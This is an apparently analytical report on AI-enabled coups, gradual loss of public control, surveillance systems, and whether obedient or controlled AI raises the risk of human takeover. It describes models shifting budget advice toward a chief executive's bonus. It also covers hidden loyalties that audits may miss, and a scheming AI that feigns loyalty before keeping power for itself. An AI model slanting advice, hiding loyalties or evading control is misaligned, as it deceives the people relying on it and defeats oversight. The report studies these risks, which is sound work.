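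A follow-up with four models provides better evidence of loyalty. All four reported to the chief executive, but in some trials the bonus went to another executive. The models raised their recommended cut by 12.2 points when the chief executive stood to gain and by 4.2 points when the other executive did.

Five of the eight models responded clearly to the chief executive's bonus, by 9.5 to 18.8 points. A general reminder to disclose conflicts of interest had an uncertain effect. In four models, explicitly telling the AI that the bonus was a conflict and must not influence its advice reduced the response from 9.7 points to 1.9. But someone has to know about the conflict and be willing to write that instruction, and a leader who benefits from the bias has little reason to do so.

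The experiment by So and Imas is only loosely relevant to coups. It covers one kind of business decision, uses several models that developers had already superseded, and has no human employees for comparison. People who report to a chief executive might well show a larger bias. Recommending a somewhat deeper budget cut is also far from obeying an order to close a legislature, which a model might refuse. The experiment does show that a reporting line can shift some models' advice towards a supervisor's private interests despite instructions to be objective, so models may show a little personal loyalty even in an institution that never asks for it.

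### Restricting dangerous capabilities to trusted users

One way to prevent misuse is to let only a few trusted people use the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both took this approach in 2026. When GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company limited access to the model's full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

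Limiting access to a small group makes sense if the main worry is misuse by strangers. Suppose an AI can find serious flaws in almost any software. If a million people can use it, some of them will be criminals, and no company can check them all. If only fifty people can use it, the company can vet each of them and review what they do. This makes misuse less likely, but it gives anyone in the group who does misuse the AI a greater advantage, because the owners of the systems they attack have no comparable AI to defend them.

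Neither company's policy is evidence of a planned power grab, and a few dozen testers at different organisations are much less worrying than one person with sole access. Forethought is more concerned about people the restrictions might not cover. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access by citing productivity, and a head of state could cite national security. Employees would struggle to stop either of them. Rules that keep a capability from the public and most staff could then leave it available to the people best placed to seize power.

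The report recommends that developers publicly share abilities such as political strategy and persuasion where possible, because these seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe if everyone has them. Hacking abilities should first be used to protect AI companies, armies and the organisations that oversee AI developers, and then be made available to a wider group of defenders. Where a capability has to stay restricted, Forethought wants several independent groups, including auditors, many of the company's employees and legislators from more than one party, to have the same access as the executives. If these groups cannot have access, they should at least see records of how others use the capability.

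People with equal access to a model may still have unequal power, because many models perform much better with more computing power to work through a problem. OpenAI's o1 went from about 20 percent to about 80 percent on a mathematics exam this way. An executive who could direct a whole data centre to a question would badly outmatch a legislator with an ordinary subscription. Each additional organisation with access also gives thieves another place to steal the model from, so sharing it widely enough to prevent a coup may bring back some of the misuse that restricting access was meant to stop.

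### Rules, audits and divided command

Developers can write rules against coups into a model specification, the document that describes how their AI should behave. Forethought's report recommends requiring AI to refuse to help with coups, and requiring AI that does AI research to refuse to create secret loyalties. These rules are hard to apply because many steps towards a coup look like legitimate work. Political lobbying is legal, and people have to find software flaws before they can repair them. A single conversation may show nothing wrong, so the report also proposes that companies keep logs and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Stricter rules would catch more of these steps, but they would also block more ordinary work, and a leader could cite the lost productivity as a reason to drop them.

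Somebody also has to decide what an ambiguous rule means. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote the rule, they may gain powers that no other reader can find in the text. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. If it interprets the rule for itself, it may accept a loophole that any sensible person would reject. Forethought has no complete solution and recommends testing the rules in advance on an enormous number of strange and controversial cases.

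Law-following AI, which would refuse illegal orders from anyone, would have prevented the coup in the military scenario if the law had clearly taken priority. It would protect less well against an executive coup, because the leader changes the law. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that current law might even allow governments to program military robots simply to follow the head of state. In a crisis, courts and officials may disagree about what is legal, and a leader could give the AI a false account of the facts. Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons never fire on their own country's citizens. This avoids many difficult legal judgements, but it leaves any human uprising to the human army, so it works only if that army is still large enough to handle one.

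Independent auditors can look for secret loyalties before an institution relies on an AI system, but audits can miss them. Companies may also refuse to give outsiders full access. The report's fallback is for an internal team to do the most detailed checks while outside auditors see less, but that team works for the executives it may need to investigate.

Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised supplier does not control the whole force. This fails if the suppliers all build on the same company's AI, so Forethought wants the underlying AI to come from different projects as well. Even then, with five equal suppliers, one compromised supplier would control 20 percent of the force. Davidson's 10 percent example suggests that this might be enough to seize power if the other 80 percent stood aside, so the other systems would have to be ready to resist.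 Using several suppliers also would not prevent open loyalty, since a head of state can require all of them to build systems that obey him.

Dividing command deals with that problem more directly. Human officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general would have to go through many people to move a large force. Alternatively, large groups of machines could act only after several people approved an order, and a court could block unlawful orders. Both arrangements bring back the chance for people to refuse orders, which automation removes, but they also slow the force down, which is hardest to justify in a crisis. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that does not rely on the AI's own judgement. However, a plotter who gained control of the switch could disable the machines that would otherwise resist.

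### Whether leaders would remove the safeguards and rivals would resist

All of these safeguards are vulnerable to the people they are supposed to restrain. A chief executive can rewrite the company's rules, and a popular president can dismiss officials who insist on legal checks. Forethought accepts a real risk that powerful leaders will remove many of the safeguards, but argues that no single leader controls some of them, such as government oversight and contract terms that the technology itself enforces. Others would be harder to remove if they were already well established and cost little. Leaders might also consider seizing power only if a clear opportunity arose, which safeguards could prevent.

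Singh's theory suggests another reply. If removing a safeguard takes a public act, such as a vote or a change to a published specification, everyone sees the warning at once and knows that others have seen it too, which makes it easier for people to resist together. They get no such warning if an executive can switch the safeguard off privately. But a public warning helps only while people still have some power to act on it, so the reply is strongest early on, before a leader has replaced most of the people who could refuse.

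A different objection is that would-be dictators would face powerful opponents. 80,000 Hours points out that people who hold power today will try hard to keep it, and that almost everyone, including most of the powerful, would lose if a small group took over. Rival AI companies could offer competing systems to governments and the public, help detect hacking and expose suspicious behaviour. Progress might also be gradual enough that no company gets far ahead. Plotters might also hold back, fearing that the AI would turn on them, although better control of AI would weaken that deterrent.

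Rival companies are likely to be most useful against a company that tries to seize power through superior AI, because they have comparable tools and a strong interest in stopping it. They offer less protection against a head of state, because a government can buy from all of them, put them under a single national project or restrict them on security grounds. Even companies that compete for customers may comply with the same order. Rivals also cannot easily oppose a plan they don't know about, and automated research would leave fewer people who could tell them.

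Efforts to prevent AI-enabled coups can also make them more likely. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company executive to seize power but easier for a government official. If each side believes the other is about to seize power, both have a reason to act first. Sharing oversight between the legislature, the courts and the executive branch would give a head of state fewer new powers to abuse than leaving it to the executive branch alone. This protection would still depend on the legislature and courts remaining independent, and a coup by a head of state usually begins by weakening them.

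## Losing public control of institutions without a coup

A government can stop serving its citizens without anyone seizing power. Suppose the companies in a rich democracy hand more of their work to AI each year because it is cheaper. Eventually the government collects most of its tax revenue from a few dozen firms, the police need fewer officers, and people get most of their news and advice from AI. Every purchase is legal, every system does what its owner asks, and elections take place on time. But after thirty years, the government depends so little on its citizens' taxes and labor that it loses very little by ignoring what voters want.

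In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation step by step. They think this loss could become global and permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever schemed.

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because economies, states and cultures need human work and cooperation to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is probably larger, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For example, no one had to design the economy to supply coffee drinkers. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid,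 and can afford it because somebody pays for that person's own work.

The United States economy still depends heavily on people as workers and consumers. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of national output, and payment for labour has stayed near 60 percent of it for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. AI may eventually compete with people at nearly every mental task, which would leave them no such work to move to. Most of the argument depends on this premise, because institutions will go on needing people if people keep a large share of the valuable work.

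### Wages, ownership and growth

Employers have several reasons to replace people once AI can do the job. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Employing people also means following minimum wage and safety rules and paying payroll taxes, and few comparable rules apply to AI. People who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, so the supply of human skill may shrink before AI can do the work.

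Wages may not fall steadily during this change. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while some tasks still require people, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. The model is an illustration, but it suggests that good pay in the early years would be little reassurance about later pay.

Money that stops going to workers goes to the owners of capital. Competition might move the profits from AI developers to chipmakers, or to the businesses that use the AI, but shareholders own all of these companies, and ownership is much more unequal than wages. Suppose the richest tenth of households own 70 percent of a country's capital and earn 30 percent of its wages. If wages make up 60 percent of national income, the richest tenth receive 46 percent (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70). If the wage share falls to 10 percent,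 they receive 66 percent, and everyone else's share drops from 54 to 34 percent. If the economy triples in the meantime, everyone else's income still rises by almost 90 percent.

Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people live well but direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might be almost free while housing and food become unaffordable.

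*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes other ways rapid growth could concentrate wealth. If most income comes from capital and land, people without either can no longer catch up through hard work. Early leaders could also buy scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value, or use a temporary lead to shape regulation in their favour.

Growth that keeps accelerating would magnify a small head start. The essay's example sets the size of an economy at time *t* to e^(*t*^*n*). With *n* = 1, growth is exponential and a country one period ahead stays about 2.7 times as large as its follower. With *n* = 2, the same head start makes the leader about 20 times as large after one period and 150 times as large after two. The follower stays one period behind, but its relative size keeps shrinking. The example leaves out trade, theft and imitation, all of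 which help followers in practice.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that obedient AI would necessarily leave its owners in charge, because a company that insists on human review of every decision may lose business to one that does not. The owner keeps the right to overrule the AI but can rarely use it without falling behind competitors. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The argument is less convincing for an owner without serious rivals. A monopolist could keep control of its AI indefinitely, in which case a few people would hold power and humanity as a whole would not have lost it to machines, though everyone else might find the two outcomes hard to tell apart.

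### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Beliefs, customs and works of art spread when people pass them on. Harmful ideas can spread too, but an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the damage. AI can now write, recommend and summarise, and it may come to do most of the reading. An idea could then spread because machines copy it easily, regardless of its effect on people.

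An early example of a pattern passing between AI systems is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from another company, would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people spread Sydney because it fascinated them, so the case shows only that a pattern can spread this way without anyone intending it.

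The evidence that AI can influence individuals is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Changing what someone does after one conversation falls far short of steering a culture, and rival persuaders may partly cancel each other out. But whoever runs the most widely used systems would have an advantage no newspaper owner has had, because those systems can argue with each person separately.

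### States that no longer need their citizens

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need did much to produce public schooling and political rights. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites accept democracy partly to avoid revolt. If AI supplies the revenue and the policing, elites have less reason to accept it.

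The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which relies on income from a resource such as oil. Its government does not need to tax people much, so they take less part in politics, and it can use the resource income to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. Suppose a tenth of taxpayers stop work in protest. A state that gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's work and spending loses about 8 percent of its income, while one that gets 5 percent from them loses half a percent and can wait for the protest to end.

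Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered a major oilfield in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive oil wealth if they are strong before it arrives. The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975 had ever fallen, although Turkey may since have become an exception. But most of those countries became rich through their citizens' work, and even Norway still relies on it, so a country that became rich mainly through AI would be a new case.

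Automation weakens soldiers' ability to restrain a government by refusing orders. It also gives the government less reason to fear losing the support of its police and soldiers if it badly mistreats the families they come from. Automation could also let a state detect a protest before it starts, so citizens could lose revolution as a last resort without ever attempting one.

The public could lose control of the law without an obvious seizure of power. If AI drafts and interprets statutes, the law may grow so complicated that people need AI to find out what their rights are. Legislators would still vote, but they would depend on AI for advice about what to pass and what existing law means.

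### How one kind of power turns into another

The sociologist Michael Mann divides social power into four kinds: ideological, economic, military and political. These overlap only partly. A billionaire can pay for a politician's campaign, but a senior civil servant usually cannot use her influence to get rich. This separation protects the public because a government that controls the army may still face hostile newspapers and rich opponents.

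AI could shift all four kinds of power away from ordinary people at once, because each has depended on large numbers of them. Companies need workers, armies need soldiers, and movements need people to spread their ideas. Political power comes partly from the other three, so people who lose those tend to lose it too. Its loss would be the hardest to repair, because people would use political power to redistribute the rest.

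The economy, culture and the state can correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can carry harmful influence just as well. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape public policy and public attitudes. Suppose voters in a more automated economy ask for a tax on AI companies to support human jobs. The companies can lobby and advertise against the tax, and point out that they already provide most of the government's revenue. If the tax fails, they grow faster and have more to spend on the next campaign, all without anyone breaking a law or trying to disempower humanity.

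### Surveillance systems in six countries

Some public institutions already use AI in ways that weaken public control. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, four from countries that democracy indexes class as democracies and two from autocracies. They traced each system from the initial idea through purchase and testing to current use, in ten stages. They relied on public material such as procurement notices, technical audits, journalism and leaked screenshots, most of it examined in July and August 2025.

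| System | Place and purpose | One finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate cameras | United States, policing | Police often log vague reasons for searches, so audits achieve little | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, policing | Officers have wide discretion over proportionate use | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, welfare fraud | In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | City dismantled it |
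| Lavender | Israel, military targeting in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China, policing | It combines medical, biometric and location data on Uyghurs | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow, metro payments by face recognition | Police used it to detain protesters | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues looked for features that support six characteristics of authoritarian rule. Coercive capacity is the executive's ability to use force and threats, and accountability erosion is the weakening of oversight. Symbolic safeguards are checks that exist on paper but don't restrain anyone. Information control includes invasive monitoring and propaganda. Anticipatory repression is acting against people before they have done anything. Boundary control is excluding particular groups from political life or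 legal protection.

The features did not divide cleanly between democracies and autocracies, although the researchers had expected large differences. Systems of both kinds linked large databases, benefited from gaps in the law and relied on rules that users could ignore. The Israeli military, for example, says that its analysts verify targets against international law, but according to investigative reports the check mostly confirmed that the target was male. In Moscow, a system introduced for convenience had by 2022 helped police detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and former protesters reported arrests before major holidays.

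Very advanced AI was not necessary either. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras collect the data, but simple rules determine who is detained. The public can therefore lose control of institutions well before AI replaces most workers, through ordinary decisions about what to buy and which databases to connect. This supports the gradual account's claims about oversight. It provides little evidence about what would happen once states no longer needed human labour, since none of the six had reached that point.

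Six cases, chosen partly because enough public information existed about them, cannot show that the type of government makes no difference. Sania and colleagues also looked only for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work. The only system that officials certainly dismantled was SlimmeCheck, in a democracy. Amsterdam dropped it after audits found bias. The decision was easier to defend because the city had tested the system before relying on it and found that it did worse than the existing method.

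### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out feedback that would slow the danger, of which Amsterdam's decision is a small example. He argues that Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe while hardly anyone organises to stop it. Jedlička finds this implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s.

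Jedlička expects people's beliefs about AI to affect events whether or not they are true, just as a sound bank can fail if enough customers think it is failing. People whose jobs or investments depend on AI might form a bloc to defend it, while those who lose work or independence might form movements against it. Many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Early signs of opposition include strikes over AI in creative industries, hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data.

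Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend the companies that supply them. Others may react against AI systems that seem to watch them or tell them what to do, since people often try to regain a freedom they feel is under threat.

Institutions also set countries on different paths, and early choices can be hard to reverse, as when Britain settled its competing railway gauges by law in 1846. Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world, because he thinks the European Union's protections for workers may soften the shock of lost jobs, while China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it. A sudden break is also possible. The expectation of extremely advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, one strong enough to change how people develop or govern it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity." Anticipation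 also prompted the calls for a slower pace in September 2026, on a much smaller scale, although company leaders made the most prominent ones.

Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection. They discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolt as well as reinforcing feedback, but they claim that these checks weaken as institutions stop needing people. Screenwriters could put pressure on film studios in 2023 because the studios still needed scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve much less, and a state with automated security might prevent a revolt from forming.

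The two accounts are compatible if people's power to resist depends on how much influence they still have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that public influence is measured out of 100, automation removes 5 points a year, and pushback restores a tenth of the current level. A public that starts at 60 loses 5 points and regains 6 in the first year, so its influence grows. If it starts at 40, it regains only 4, and its net losses grow each year until it has no influence left after about 17 years. Early resistance could therefore succeed where the same effort a few years later would fail. The outcome depends mostly on whether people notice the change while their influence is still above the threshold, which is 50 in this example, and comfortable living standards could make them slower to notice.

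Kulveit's group says much less about why resistance would fail in the early years, when workers and voters still have real power, and Jedlička's criticism holds on this point. The main reason the group gives is competition, since a country that limits AI may fall behind one that does not. Whether the loss becomes global depends heavily on how strong this pressure is. If five major powers each had an independent 60 percent chance of sliding into disempowerment, the chance of all five doing so would be about 8 percent. It would be far higher if competition caused the rest to follow whenever one did.

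Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. His critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely but does not rule one out. Neither side offers its own probability, but Kulveit's group quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance, on top of other risks, that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. If he were right, controlling AI would leave most of the danger in place, but his estimate is one person's judgement and far more pessimistic than the argument alone can justify.

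### Redistribution and better government

Voters could respond by taxing AI profits and sharing the money. 80,000 Hours notes that existing institutions might redistribute enough by default. In the earlier example, a tax that moved 20 percent of national income from the richest tenth to everyone else would restore the old shares. The country would be three times as rich, and nobody would need a job to live well.

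Redistributing income from AI solves the economic problem by making people depend on the state. A government that taxes workers needs them to be productive and reasonably willing to pay, but one that hands out income from AI does not. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such a government also gains power over its citizens, since it can threaten to stop the payments. They call this "shifting the burden." Redistribution still helps, but it makes people's income depend on politics when their political influence is under pressure.

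Giving people lasting ownership might avoid some of this. If every citizen held shares in AI companies, their income would not depend on each year's government budget. But the state would still have to protect those shares, and a government that no longer feared its citizens could dilute or confiscate them. Ownership therefore works best alongside courts and elections that still have some independent power.

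AI might also strengthen democracy. It could make government more transparent, or combine the preferences of millions of people in more detail than a vote allows, as 80,000 Hours suggests. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that argue for each person's interests and can keep up with the AI systems on the other side. A citizen with a capable delegate could understand a 2,000-page bill and object to it in time. Reliably obedient AI would help here, provided that the delegate obeys the citizen and not the company that runs it. But delegates wouldn't necessarily give citizens leverage, because a government could read a perfect summary of what its people want and still ignore it.

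The speed of change is another obstacle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a century of technological change is likely to take place in ten years. A four-year term of office would then contain forty years of change at the old pace. Better AI advisers would help, but the paper warns against leaving every problem to them, because some solutions work only in advance. For example, rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the eventual winner would have much less reason to agree.

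Mistakes could also become harder to undo. The essay describes how a regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and replace its workforce with fresh copies indefinitely. An institution that had drifted away from the public could preserve its priorities in the same way, so a slow decline might become permanent.

Kulveit's group want governments to track how much human influence remains, for instance by measuring AI's share of the economy, the complexity of new laws and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more money it costs them. They offer no complete plan for preventing gradual disempowerment and say nobody else has one.

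### Who sets the limits on use

A dispute in 2026 shows how small a part the public may play in deciding how AI is used. Early in the year, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic challenged in court. Anthropic's restrictions offered some protection, since the law may permit surveillance that most citizens would reject. But they were contract terms, and a customer could look for another supplier with fewer restrictions. If the department got its way, the only limits would come from existing laws, written by people who had never imagined the technology. Either way, a legislature would not have decided which uses of AI the public would accept.

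The other event was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*. On 4 October, he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

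Even without legal powers, outside auditors might notice problems that a company would prefer to keep quiet. The accord could also become the basis for binding rules, as voluntary standards sometimes do. Until then, it resembles the symbolic safeguards that Sania and colleagues found in systems already in use, because citizens cannot ask a court to enforce a company's promises even if an auditor finds that the company has broken them.

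## Whether more obedient AI makes human takeover more likely

Coups and the slow loss of public control could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Some philosophers go further and claim that making AI obedient increases the danger from the people it obeys. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take up an argument Simon Friederich made in 2023. He argued that if an AI aligned with its operators is powerful enough to dominate humanity, people with a monopoly or near-monopoly on it could dominate humanity too. A disobedient AI would be little use to them, because they could not rely on it to carry out a long plan.

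The danger would last as long as somebody controlled such an AI. A careful first operator might retire, lose an election or be changed by power. If there were an independent 1 percent chance each year that the current operator would attempt a takeover, the chance of at least one attempt in a century would be about 63 percent. This argument holds only if one group is far ahead, though, since several groups with equally good AI might hold one another back.

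### Making alignment easier for everyone

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, worries more about many people having obedient AI than about a monopoly on it. He is responding to a proposal in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. A language agent is built around a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Its owner can state a goal in plain words and read the stored sentences to see why the agent acted as it did.

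Language agents might avoid some familiar mistakes. In one experiment that Yum describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it kept hoarding keys. A language agent that knew what the keys were for should collect only as many as it needed.

Yum agrees that language agents would make alignment easier, but argues that this includes alignment with harmful goals. Armies, repressive governments and criminal groups have strong reasons to attempt this, and states might do so out of fear of their rivals. They might try even if they wrongly believed that alignment had become easy. He concludes that language agents would probably do more harm than good.

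That last step is much weaker than the others. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that there may be a trade-off but objects that Yum never compares the world with language agents to the world without them. Yum weighs benefits such as better cancer detection against harms such as cyberattacks and wider surveillance, but most of these would come from general progress in AI whether or not anyone solved alignment. His list of harms also omits a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which language agents are supposed to make less likely. Yum does suggest that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when translation software garbles a name, but people who fear misalignment are thinking of advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended.

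Suppose an alignment method lowers the chance of a rogue AI catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5 to 9 percent. If both kinds of catastrophe are equally bad and never coincide, the method is worth adopting. Misuse would have to be more than two and a half times as bad as a rogue AI catastrophe for the method to do more harm than good. Neither philosopher estimates the real numbers, so the reply shows that Yum's case is incomplete, but not that alignment makes the world safer overall.

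### Which methods worsen the trade-off

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the conflict as a question about actual techniques, not about how alignment is defined. They assume an AI that pursues goals and is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. They call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), though it is close to what others call superintelligence. Such an AI will probably seek power if it is misaligned, because power helps with almost any goal, while an aligned one gives its power to whoever it is aligned with.

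Alignment does not necessarily increase misuse. If an AI were aligned with every being whose interests matter, nobody would be left outside that group to exploit. An AI's alignment might also be static, meaning that its goals match a person's present goals but do not change when that person's goals do. Such an AI would be a poor tool for a usurper whose plans kept changing. But it would also become misaligned if its owners changed their minds for good reasons.

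Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that several existing methods make misuse easier. One is learning from feedback, in which developers use ratings of a model's answers, by people or by another model, to train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Being helpful and honest also makes a model more useful to criminals. Training for harmlessness is meant to prevent this, but a small amount of further training can undo it. The researchers who developed one version of the technique acknowledged that it makes harmful models easier to build. Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power, but it can just as well make the model less honest or more inclined to seek power. At present, mostly developers and people who obtain a model's weights can use it.

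Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct its goals, creates the sharpest conflict. Developers want it in case their first attempt at alignment goes wrong, but a usurper who takes over the laboratory could use it to redirect the same AI towards conquest. An AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might try to stop the usurper, and would probably succeed if it were far more capable than people. But it might also resist its rightful owners when they tried to fix a mistake. The worst combination is an AI that is aligned well enough to carry out complicated orders but would still obey terrible ones.

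The trade-off is weaker for some other kinds of work. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, so that users cannot get around its limits. This does not help if the designers chose bad limits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider control methods promising, especially if these methods use information about who is using an AI and how. They put more hope in governance, because outside risk assessments, legal liability and less racing between developers should reduce both takeover by AI and misuse by people. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it spreads power and helps independent safety researchers but also lets many more people misuse the model.

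They do not conclude that developers should give up on alignment, which may be worthwhile even if it always increases misuse somewhat. They examined only a few techniques, and much of their evidence comes from people misusing models far weaker than the AI they have in mind. Alignment plausibly increases misuse, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Safety work that speeds up development

Kirk-Giannini's comparison assumes that AI research continues at its normal pace with or without a new alignment strategy. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that alignment work changes that pace. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence confers, and thinks it matters much less whether people or machines wield it.

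Deep understanding of nature has both good and terrible uses. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and electronics, and to nuclear weapons. Nielsen worries that nature may contain a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easy-to-make technology that could kill most of humanity. He does not claim to know that one exists, but superintelligence might quickly find something that people would have taken centuries to discover, or would never have found. One company's aligned model could refuse to help, but armies and others who want fewer restrictions could use much the same training techniques to build models that would help.

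Nielsen's main example of safety work speeding up development is training on human feedback, which made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. ChatGPT's success then helped start an expensive race to build more capable AI. Companies pay for this kind of safety because customers want it, so Nielsen thinks additional effort would usually do more good in governance and defences outside the companies. He accepts that superintelligence needs to be aligned, but he compares the field to a swimmer with weak arms who trains nothing else, which helps at first but won't get the swimmer to the Olympics.

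OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument, since better alignment would presumably have meant an earlier release. But the company released another model within about two months. If developers respond to poor alignment by waiting only briefly, or by releasing badly behaved models anyway, giving up alignment work would make AI more dangerous without delaying it much. Nielsen's argument is much stronger if poor alignment would delay development for years.

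Byrnes objects that if a single superintelligence will dominate the world, its alignment matters more than anything else. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only part of making such a world safe, and that companies would supply plenty of alignment. He also thinks alignment work has probably made a single dominant AI less likely, even while bringing superintelligence closer.

Another objection is that institutions have coped with new destructive power before. People in 5000 BCE might have expected disaster if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times their destructive power, yet later societies developed courts and the separation of powers. Nielsen agrees that better governance helped, but sees no guarantee that it will keep up with superintelligence. Fire is a modest example of how much defence can cost when destruction is easy. Humans have had millennia of practice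 at controlling fire, yet the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost about $55 billion.

Yum and Nielsen mostly describe destruction by many possible actors, whereas Friederich's argument is about domination by a few. Concentrating AI in a few hands reduces the first danger but increases the second. Therefore, even if obedient AI makes "misuse" more likely, readers can infer little about human takeover without knowing who would have the AI.

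### Safeguards that restrain the operator

All these arguments are mainly about alignment. Control limits an AI's options, and some of those limits can also apply to its operator. With the shared approval and independent access to records that Forethought recommends, an executive plotting a takeover would face some of the same obstacles as a scheming AI. In that case, better control would make human takeover less likely.

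But control also makes an untrustworthy AI useful, including to someone plotting to seize power. If a company had excellent protection against rogue AI but exempted its chief executive from oversight, the executive would have a dependable workforce for a coup. Whether control increases the danger from people therefore depends heavily on who runs the controls.

This distinction weakens any general claim that controlling AI empowers tyrants. It is less reassuring about companies' incentives, since a company has its own reasons to stop its AI from escaping but may have none to restrain its leaders.

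### Usurpers who misjudge their AI

The risk that a poorly understood AI would keep power for itself should deter some plotters, but only if they recognise the risk. A scheming AI would have a strong reason to appear loyal until the leader depended on it.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody uses AI to seize control of the world, and that a misaligned AI would keep the power for itself. If half of the AIs used this way are reliably obedient, there is a 5 percent chance of lasting human rule and a 5 percent chance of AI rule. If 90 percent are obedient, the chance of human rule rises to 9 percent and the chance of AI rule falls to 1 percent, but the total risk is still 10 percent. The total rises only if reliable AI encourages more attempts or makes them more likely to succeed. If it rose to 14 percent, with 90 percent of AIs still obedient, the chance of human rule would be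 12.6 percent.

More obedient AI makes human takeover more likely partly by replacing AI takeovers that a reckless human would have started anyway. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that even partial alignment could be enough for someone to commit a single catastrophic act of misuse.

Controlling near-human AI could make human takeover possible even if superintelligence remains uncontrollable. A dictator could not rule through a superintelligence that obeys nobody, but may not need one. Even at the low end of Forethought's estimate, near-human copies could supply the labour of about 5 million people, and they might do much of the work of officials, engineers and analysts. Control is best suited to these near-human systems.

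Such a regime would be permanent only if it also stopped everyone, including its own researchers, from building a superintelligence it could not control. A national dictator would struggle to do that in other countries. A world government that used near-human AI to inspect every large data centre might manage it, but it would first have to gain control of the world without superintelligence.

### Armies under civilian command

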